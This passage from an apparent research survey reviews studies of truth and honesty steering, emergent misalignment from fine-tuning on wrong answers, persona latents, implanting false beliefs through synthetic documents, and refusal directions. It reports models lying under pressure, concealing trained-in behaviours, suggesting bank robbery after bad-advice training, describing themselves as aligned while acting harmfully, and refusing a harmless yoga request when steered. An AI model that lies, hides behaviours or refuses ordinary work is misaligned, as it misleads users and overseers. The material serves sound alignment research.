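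A direction from FACTors typically lost 5 to 10% of its original accuracy when used on LIAR, as did one from LIAR when used on FACTors. A direction from AVeriTeC lost up to 20% on FACTors. All three directions came from the same true-or-false question, so we should expect some transfer even if the datasets share no notion of falsehood.

### Unknown, mistaken and misleading claims

Better training data would not fix every failure, because a model may know nothing about a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned whether that is true. Across 16 models, probes with only two outcomes often confidently classed such statements as true or false, even when they could abstain.

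A model whose training ended months ago can't have learned whether a rumour about yesterday's events is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that can label a statement "neither" as well as true or false, and it was more accurate and transferred better between subjects than probes without that third option. Such a detector could send the rumour to a search tool or a human fact-checker instead of guessing. It might work less well on real rumours, because the researchers used invented names to stand in for unknown facts, and those names look odd in a way that names in the news don't. They say these stand-ins need further validation.

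Popular myths that the model represents as true are harder to detect, because a probe will tend to classify them as true. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on widely repeated falsehoods, which are the ones a model is most likely to have learned from its training text. *Social Priors* (2026) makes use of this tendency. It fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model so that each treated one of four accounts of the world as true and the other three as false. To check which account a copy had learned, it measured where that account's claims fell along a truth direction from the original model and compared the result with the average for the other three. The direction is used there to measure what each copy has learned, regardless of the facts.

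Finally, a claim can mislead without containing a false sentence, like the figure on vaccinated deaths. Dataset labels tend to capture this poorly. Barcelos and colleagues had to reduce PolitiFact's six ratings to two and counted "Half True" as true, so their classifier learned to accept claims that PolitiFact considers only partly accurate.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that wording can mislead a model even when the number is right. They trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, and in one experiment they varied the number of people and the wording separately. Posts with the misleading wording led models to say the arrests had happened even when the number stayed at 24 instead of the inflated count, so a check on the number alone would have missed those posts.

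### Features about misinformation as a subject

Sparse autoencoders sometimes find latents that seem to match the category a developer wants. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, lists one from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Its automatic description is "terms related to conspiracy theories and misinformation", and it is active on about one token in 300. The entry's list of words that the latent makes more likely to come next starts with "disinformation", "debunk", "debunked" and "misinformation", and includes "hoax" and "falsehood" a little further down.

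These words are used to talk about misinformation, both in articles that rebut a rumour and in posts that call climate change a hoax. The sentence "mRNA vaccines change human DNA" is false but contains none of them. If the description is right, this latent should respond more to a fact-check of that sentence than to the sentence itself. Turning it down might make the model write "debunked" less often, which would reduce rebuttals as much as rumours.

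Researchers could settle whether such a latent tracks falsehood or the topic of misinformation by comparing its responses to a false claim, a true claim in equally plain language, and a rebuttal of the false claim. A latent for falsehood should respond to the false claim but not the true one, while a latent for the topic should respond mainly to the rebuttal. The Neuronpedia entry for this latent has no example passages, so its word list and description are the only evidence of what it tracks.

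### Steering towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, that steering could make a model's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head, one of the many parallel parts of the attention mechanism in each layer, to separate true answers from false ones. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of those heads towards the truth as the model wrote. In Alpaca, a small instruction-trained model of the time, this raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller, and stronger steering made answers less helpful. The researchers also had to score informativeness, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA.

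The proposed explanation was that models can encode a correct answer internally without giving it. In LLaMA-7B, a probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Steering could close that gap only where the model already encoded the right answer.

Later evidence for truth steering is mixed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements off just before the key word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activation along a truth direction. They then compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random word of the same length. The direction from their three-outcome probe affected the correct word more, by about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a direction computed as a simple difference of averages. However, a random word is an easier comparison than a plausible wrong answer, which the SimpleQA steering test used. In that test,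 truth directions had almost no effect.

### Steering towards honesty

Steering has done better when the aim is to stop a model from contradicting itself. The usual test is MASK, which is designed to separate lying from being wrong (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). Each of its 1,500 items concerns a claim with a known answer. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the answer, and neutral prompts ask about the claim directly. One of the six types of pressure is a request to write disinformation. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the facts.

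Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). Evasive answers don't count as lies.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, studied where in a model to steer. They found an honesty direction at every layer by telling the model to act as if it were honest or dishonest and comparing the activations. Instead of steering at one layer, they steered at all of them, with the strength at layer ℓ following a bell curve:

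α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The curve peaks at μ, the middle layer, and σ sets its width. This raised MASK honesty in all seven models they tried, and beat steering at the best single layer in six. Three of the seven show the range of results:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

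The gains depended on how the steering was distributed across layers. When Góral and colleagues spread the same total strength evenly over a band of layers in the Llama model, honesty fell to 11.9, well below the score without steering. They chose their settings using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, which probably inflates the gains slightly. They tested mainly on MASK, so their results give little evidence about what else the steering changed.

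### One honesty direction in four settings

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, studied both honesty and side effects. They gave 50 scenarios to Llama-3.3-70B. In each one, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They instructed the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They then averaged the activations over each response, trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, and took the honesty direction from the classifier.

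They steered in three ways. The simplest adds the same amount to every token's activation. The other two leave a token alone unless it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. If ρ is the token's position along the direction and m is the boundary, then for any token with ρ < m:

- target steering moves it to a fixed point s, well inside the honest side
- mirror steering moves it to ρ + 2α(m − ρ), so that with α = 1 it ends up as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it

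If m = 0, s = 10 and α = 1, a token at −4 moves to 10 with target steering and to 4 with mirror steering. A token at −0.1, which is barely on the dishonest side, moves to 10 with target steering but only to 0.1 with mirror steering.

Herbster and colleagues then used the same direction in four new settings. The first two were MASK and Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates. In Among Us, the researchers steered only the impostors. The third was AuditBench, where an investigator has to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The fourth was a copy of the model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on risky financial material.

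| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Games the crewmates won | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| Harmful fine-tuned copy | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

This is the best evidence so far that a single direction can control lying. The direction came from a model's reports about its own mistakes, but it also affected what the model said about public facts and events in a game. It also worked unadjusted on fine-tuned copies of the model. The researchers haven't tested it on sycophancy, where ordinary truth probes did little better than chance.

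However, part of the effect may come from making the model less obedient. In the researchers' tests, instructions to deflect cut the honesty score from 93 to 24 out of 100. Steering every token, including the instructions, raised it to between 62 and 77, but steering only the response raised it to between 38 and 42. So at least half of the improvement depended on changing how the model processed the instructions. Weaker obedience can't be the whole explanation, because the AuditBench models had learned through training to conceal things without being instructed to.

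Steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The unsteered model scored 82.2%, compared with 78.9% under mirror steering and 65.8% under target steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger drop to target steering needlessly moving ordinary text a long way when it happens to fall just on the dishonest side of the boundary, like the token at −0.1.

The Among Us result shows a different kind of drawback. Players are supposed to bluff in that game, although the result counts as a success in the experiment. A control that stops a model from playing an impostor might also stop it from writing a convincing liar in a novel.

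### Honest errors

Honesty steering brings a model's statements closer to what it represents as true, whereas truth steering is meant to bring them closer to the facts. These aims coincide when the model is right, but a model that has learned something false will repeat the error if it is perfectly honest.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose every claim is a yes-or-no matter, the model's own view is right on a share a of them, and it reports its view honestly on a share h. A false statement is then either an honest error or a lie about something the model has right:

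share of false statements = h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a

If the model believes something false and lies about it, its statement comes out true. The results below use the MMLU scores for a and the MASK scores for h, and assume that h is 1 when there is no pressure to lie.

| Steering | a | h | False under pressure | False without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.536 | 48% | 18% |
| Target | 0.658 | 0.812 | 40% | 34% |
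| Mirror | 0.789 | 0.755 | 35% | 21% |

These aren't predictions, because MMLU and MASK use different questions, MMLU offers four options instead of two, and the formula ignores evasive answers. The ranking is still useful, though. Target steering makes the model more honest than mirror steering does, but it also leads to more false statements because it damages the model's knowledge. In ordinary use, when nobody is pressuring the model to lie, both methods make its answers less accurate, so it would make more sense to turn honesty steering on when there is some sign of pressure than to leave it on all the time.

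Honesty steering is suited to misinformation that contradicts what the model has learned, such as false articles written on request and possibly some political censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines three Chinese models with honesty scores below 30%, on the premise that they have knowledge they don't disclose. Honesty steering doesn't help when a model repeats an old vaccine figure that it learned as true. If a user supplied the new figure and asked the model to use it, steering could conceivably make matters worse by pushing the model back towards the old one.

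Truth steering can't supply the new figure either, so correcting the old one takes new training or an outside source.

Neither approach has a good record on claims that are accurate but misleading. Herbster and colleagues counted omissions as dishonest in their own scenarios, where the model had to disclose a particular mistake. But MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so an honesty score of 81.2% doesn't measure how often the model would pass on a correct figure for deaths among vaccinated people without mentioning how many people were vaccinated.

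## Does training on falsehoods about one subject spread to others?

Another way to look for a single control is to train a model on falsehoods about one subject and check its behavior on others. The outcome depends largely on whether the model comes to represent the falsehoods as true. Models trained to give answers they represent as wrong often start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, though the clearest change is in harmful conduct rather than factual error. Models that come to represent a false claim as true use it when reasoning about related matters, but seem to change much less elsewhere.

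### Wrong advice that makes a model harmful

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. So the spread seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions, as well as on the code itself.

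Insecure code isn't a false statement, though. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested false material more directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they collected a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set.

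Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned to a similar degree, and none of the correct sets did. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, but the scoring could explain the difference. The researchers treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

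Training on wrong answers made a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests about as misaligned as the version that had, so the wrong answers weren't simply undoing safety training. Wang and colleagues also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it that training can strengthen.

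However, these scores don't measure how much false content a model produces. Wang and colleagues used 44 test questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a calm, confident error about vaccines might not count.

### Separating harm from factual error

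To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They compared the latents' activity before and after fine-tuning and shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each one and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest latent responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers call it the toxic persona latent. Several others respond to sarcasm or satire, including one that responds to sarcastic bad advice and another to descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

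These latents do not all make the model less accurate, as they should if they were parts of a general concept of falsehood. The toxic persona latent led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas the sarcasm and satire latent could increase factual errors. Among the fine-tuned copies, those trained on subtle errors were less likely to recommend illegal acts than those trained on obvious errors, and the copy trained on insecure code gave incorrect answers less often than the copies trained on wrong advice. Harm and factual error can therefore vary separately, even when the same kind of training increases both.

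Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with those characters' other habits. Consistent with this, the reasoning models they rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned an alternative character, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

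Retraining on accurate data about one subject can also reduce misalignment caused by training on another. Thirty-five short training steps on secure code removed almost all of the misalignment from the copy trained on insecure code, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left a rate of only 0.5%. But the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Health advice had suppressed the bad character without fully correcting the coding habit that produced it. By analogy, training on accurate health information might restore a model's general behaviour while leaving specific errors about elections in place.

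### Directions for a reckless speaker

Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.

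For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. Each set of four spans a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. So the model represented a reckless speaker in partly the same way across domains before any training on bad advice.

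Nadaf then tested whether this subspace matters for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when the removed subspace was a random one of the same size. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, produced misalignment that grew with the strength of the intervention:

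| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad-advice training, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Same training, persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same training, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original model, persona subspace added at five rising strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that the model can use these directions to behave badly across subjects. It's weaker evidence that they control only the spread, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its tendency to give such advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale of 0 to 1. Nadaf derived the measures of spread and bad advice from the same alignment score, so anything that made the model's answers nicer in general would improve both.

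Timing also matters, since removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a related set of directions. This somewhat reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a capable bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Applying the same constraint to random directions gave a score of 9.56.

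These results all come from one model, and a well-known result did not replicate in it. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the same code presented as material for a security course did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Without the educational framing, the first step of training pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment, but this difference did not appear in the model's answers.

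### More than one bad character

Persona latents also control misalignment in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. This produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35%. Steering with a single latent, one that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant, raised the rate to 62% in a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on good advice.

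Other latents gave the models different faults. The three strongest in Gemma 2 9B led respectively to grandiose declarations of power, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Suppressing a latent that caused misalignment did not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest latent failed to fix the fine-tuned copies in every domain.

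Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. One explanation is that text about villains may not be enough, and the model has to be trained to answer as one. The researchers can't rule out that the wording of the machine-written text caused the misalignment instead.

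If training produced a single malicious character, we might also expect the models to describe themselves as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on six fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. To measure harm, they asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and kept the most harmful answer to each question.

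| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The copies in the last three rows behaved harmfully while identifying as aligned, and they tended not to pick out their harmful answers as their own. Given a choice between its own answer and an alternative, the insecure-code copy recognised its harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. On separate self-assessment questions, however, these copies rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did.

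In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every copy. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different training data produces different variants of the bad persona. It's also possible that self-description is a separate learned habit and a poor guide to the character behind the answers. Either way, a model that gives wrong legal advice can sincerely describe itself as a well-behaved assistant, so developers can't rely on asking it about its own behaviour.

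### Training without false statements

Factually defensible training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly, which suggests that the effect doesn't require a concept of misinformation. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 100 questions about food safety. One version of the answers was pseudoscience. Another was accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of clean and contaminated food. They also made 50 examples of supplement marketing that used only claims supported by research but emphasised them selectively to sell a product.

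They then gave the models prompts that expressed dangerous delusions, and scored how much each model pushed back.

| Training data | Pushback score |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 |
| Accurate food-safety answers in a wellness tone | 0.58 |
| Supported but selective supplement marketing | 0.59 |
| Pseudoscientific food-safety answers | 0.10 |

Training on pseudoscience about food made the model far less willing to challenge delusions. Graham and colleagues report that food-safety training also led to more agreement with users who expressed false health beliefs. When asked what it thought about various groups of people, the model trained on pseudoscience expressed extreme views in 69% of its answers, compared with none of the original model's. It also scored much higher on tests of both far-right and far-left content, so it hadn't just adopted a political position.

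The smaller drops came from data without false claims. Selective marketing can count as misinformation when it misleads, so that result alone might fit a broad concept of misinformation. The wellness-tone result is harder to explain that way because the content was accurate. Some of the drop may be a general effect of fine-tuning, since Graham and colleagues cite earlier findings that almost any fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

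Their political experiments support the same conclusion without that problem. Training on 200 defensible, right-leaning answers about economics moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, while left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. The model's answers barely changed on neutral topics, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. The model evidently already associated these views with one another, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. A tone or viewpoint can therefore spread in much the same way as bad advice.

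### False claims that a model accepts

Developers can also train a model to accept a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a fact: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights that seem to store the original fact, and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. For the last method, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other texts as if the claim were true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

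One implanted claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far such claims had spread, researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on synthetic documents used the implanted facts in these kinds of tasks, as did prompted models, but models with edited weights mostly did not.

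Models trained on synthetic documents held to the false claims under pressure more firmly than prompted models did. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced the prompted models' support for the false claims, but only slightly reduced that of the models trained on documents. The document-trained models also kept their position through four rounds of debate with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade it. In a smaller test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

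Truth probes mostly agreed with the models' answers. For all but the most absurd claims, a probe trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B to find any direction that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of the claims about events after the model's training and three out of five plausible claims about earlier events, so a truth direction can't be used to pick out those claims for correction.

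Claims that contradict basic knowledge are harder to implant, and a model's acceptance of them can be partial and depend on how it is asked. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In these results, false claims spread to the subjects they have consequences for. A model taught that cakes bake at a higher temperature changes a bakery's maintenance budget because a hotter oven wears out sooner, but the false temperature gives it no reason to make errors about vaccines. One exception came from the training method. When the training documents had no marker at the start and were not mixed with ordinary web pages, the models tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The models were repeating a particular claim, which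 is different from a general tendency to say false things.

### When the answer changes but the decision doesn't

A false answer may not spread far, even within a subject. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each false capital 1,000 times, and compared them with copies trained on the same text with the right capitals.

Their main test was a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about a country, each asking whether its capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. If a model has switched from Paris to Berlin, the rule should now pick Berlin. Results for four of the eight models show the range:

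| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital, true training | Game picks the false capital, false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Across all eight models, preference for the false capital reached 95.8 to 100% in the direct test, but the models picked false answers only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthful training. The direct test compares only the true capital with the false one, so it makes the change look as large as possible.

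The game makes it look smaller. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, and the false card beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, ignoring ties. Suppose each answer independently favours Berlin 30% of the time. The chance of three or more is then

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08

so a considerable shift in the answers would produce a false pick in only 8% of games. Other errors can add to the damage. In Gemma-2-9B, false training cut the share of correct picks from 88.1% to 61.7%, far more than the rise in false picks explains.

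A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With half as many repetitions, the smallest Qwen model preferred the true capital on that test in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model switched its pick from the true capital to the false one.

These results probably differ from those of Slocum and colleagues partly because of the training text. They found that the variety of their documents was a major reason implanted facts spread to related reasoning. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" may teach a model how to finish that sentence without changing much else it represents about France.

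Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on the correct capitals to try to repair the damage. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training. After correction, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had seen only true statements picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same extra training.

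The corrected models hadn't retained the false capital, which came up in only 25 of 825 games. Their yes-or-no answers had become nearly useless, since they said "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. The failure also depended on how the researchers had introduced the false statements. When they had added these alongside the true ones, corrected models still picked the right card in 82.7% of games. The correction experiments with a reliable comparison used only one model and three runs, so they show that a model can give the corrected answer and still make wrong decisions that depend on it, but not how often this happens.

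Tian and Rizoiu's most direct evidence about other subjects comes from the MMLU exam. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 percentage points lower than before. Truthful training on the same text lowered the score almost as much, with a difference of 0.31 points, which is within the margin of error. A similar experiment with a false fact about the spleen gave a difference of 0.21 points. Almost all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

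More spreads when the training text tells a story. After training on the misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced these claims did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers included the posts' figure of 183 arrests. The misleading account spread to summaries and public briefings, but only about the same fires.

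### One flipped fact

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) examines acceptance and emergent misalignment together. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, none of which were harmful in themselves. A language model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. An answer at the mildest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the worst level might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

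As the mathematics answers used for training became more wrong, the model's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was strongly correlated with how implausible the answers were to the original model (a correlation above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions). After fine-tuning, the models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data but still favoured the correct option in multiple-choice questions on the same subject, so in the terms used here they were lying about arithmetic.

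This appears to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. But "subtle" and "obvious" describe how an answer looks to a reader, and GPT-4o may have recognised both kinds as bad advice, especially since they came from the same model. The mildest mathematics errors, by contrast, were often careless slips at the end of a sound solution, and a model might not treat such a slip as wrong. Another difference from the mathematics errors is that the bad advice could hurt someone.

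In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each one they made three sets of answers to the same questions:

- a true set, in which Leave won
- an instructed-false set, written by a model under orders to answer incorrectly as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false
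- an immersive-false set, written by a model whose instructions described a world in which Remain had won and told it that it knew this to be true

They removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the new models saw only questions and answers. A truth probe then measured how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated text)

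For example, if the true statements average 3 on the probe, the false ones average 1, and the standard deviation is 2, the surviving belief is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If training reverses the two averages, the surviving belief becomes −1, and the model now represents the false statements as truer than the true ones.

Training on the true sets did not change misalignment. Among the models trained on instructed-false sets, those that kept more belief in the truth were more misaligned. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. All of these models asserted the false claim, so they differed in what they represented as true. Immersive-false training caused less misalignment than instructed-false training on 11 of the 12 facts. After it, most models represented the false claim as truer than the correct one.

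Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned by asserting what it still represents as false. Their evidence is good for its size, but correlational. At the same level of surviving belief, immersive-false training caused less misalignment, so something besides belief must matter. A model told to be wrong may write slightly differently, and a simple classifier was able to tell the two kinds of training set apart by their wording. The researchers also haven't tested training on synthetic documents, the method that implanted beliefs most deeply for Slocum and colleagues.

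### A character that gives bad answers

The findings are better explained by the model learning a character than by it having a concept of misinformation. A model trained to keep asserting what it knows to be false may take on other traits it associates with liars. Measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness all rose in the models trained on wrong answers. People who repeat a false claim in good faith are not lying, which would explain why training on accepted falsehoods does less damage elsewhere.

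Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because the effects of training on insecure code or defensible economics answers also spread to other subjects. It may be one of several clues to the kind of speaker the model should imitate, along with tone, viewpoint and apparent intent. Describing the result as "a character" is also a simplification, since the resulting models differ in what they do wrong and how they describe themselves.

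It's less certain how much false content spreads with the character. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found little change in MMLU scores, even in badly misaligned models. But multiple-choice scores might not reveal the problem, because the same models favoured correct options on the subject where they wrote wrong answers. A better test would count false statements in free-form answers on subjects outside the training data, and compare the rate with that of a model trained on true answers.

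If a developer's training data contains false claims about vaccines, the right check depends on whether the model has accepted them. If the model still represents the claims as false, the damage may show up in its answers to unrelated questions. Filters are unlikely to catch this in advance, since a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set. If the model has accepted the claims, its answers to unrelated questions may look fine, and the developer would have to ask it about vaccines, including decisions that depend on them.

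## Is safety refusal produced by one mechanism or several?

Developers want a model to decline harmful requests on every subject, whereas they don't intend bad advice in the training data to make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In most of the open models that researchers have examined, pushing the activations along a single direction is enough to make the model decline almost any request. Refusal may still involve more than one mechanism, because models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they are about to decline it. Refusals for other reasons, such as a missing detail in the question, only partly share the mechanisms of safety refusal.

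### How training teaches a model to decline

Safety training usually uses example conversations and preferences between replies. In the examples, harmful requests get refusals and harmless ones get helpful answers, and developers fine-tune the model to make those replies more probable. To collect preferences, they have the model write two or more replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one, which should be a refusal only if the request is harmful. Further training makes the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The training includes harmless requests because rewarding refusals alone would teach the model to decline everything.

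Refusals tend to use the same few phrases whatever the subject. A request for a false article about vaccines and a request for help with a burglary can both get a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't". Training therefore connects many kinds of request to a few similar openings. True answers have no such shared opening, which may be one reason refusal has proved easier to steer than truth.

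Safety training may also strengthen a capacity to refuse that base models already have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them.

### One direction in 13 models

The claim that refusal depends on one direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference training. The researchers compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gave a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions. For each model, they kept the direction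 that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B would normally list the physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

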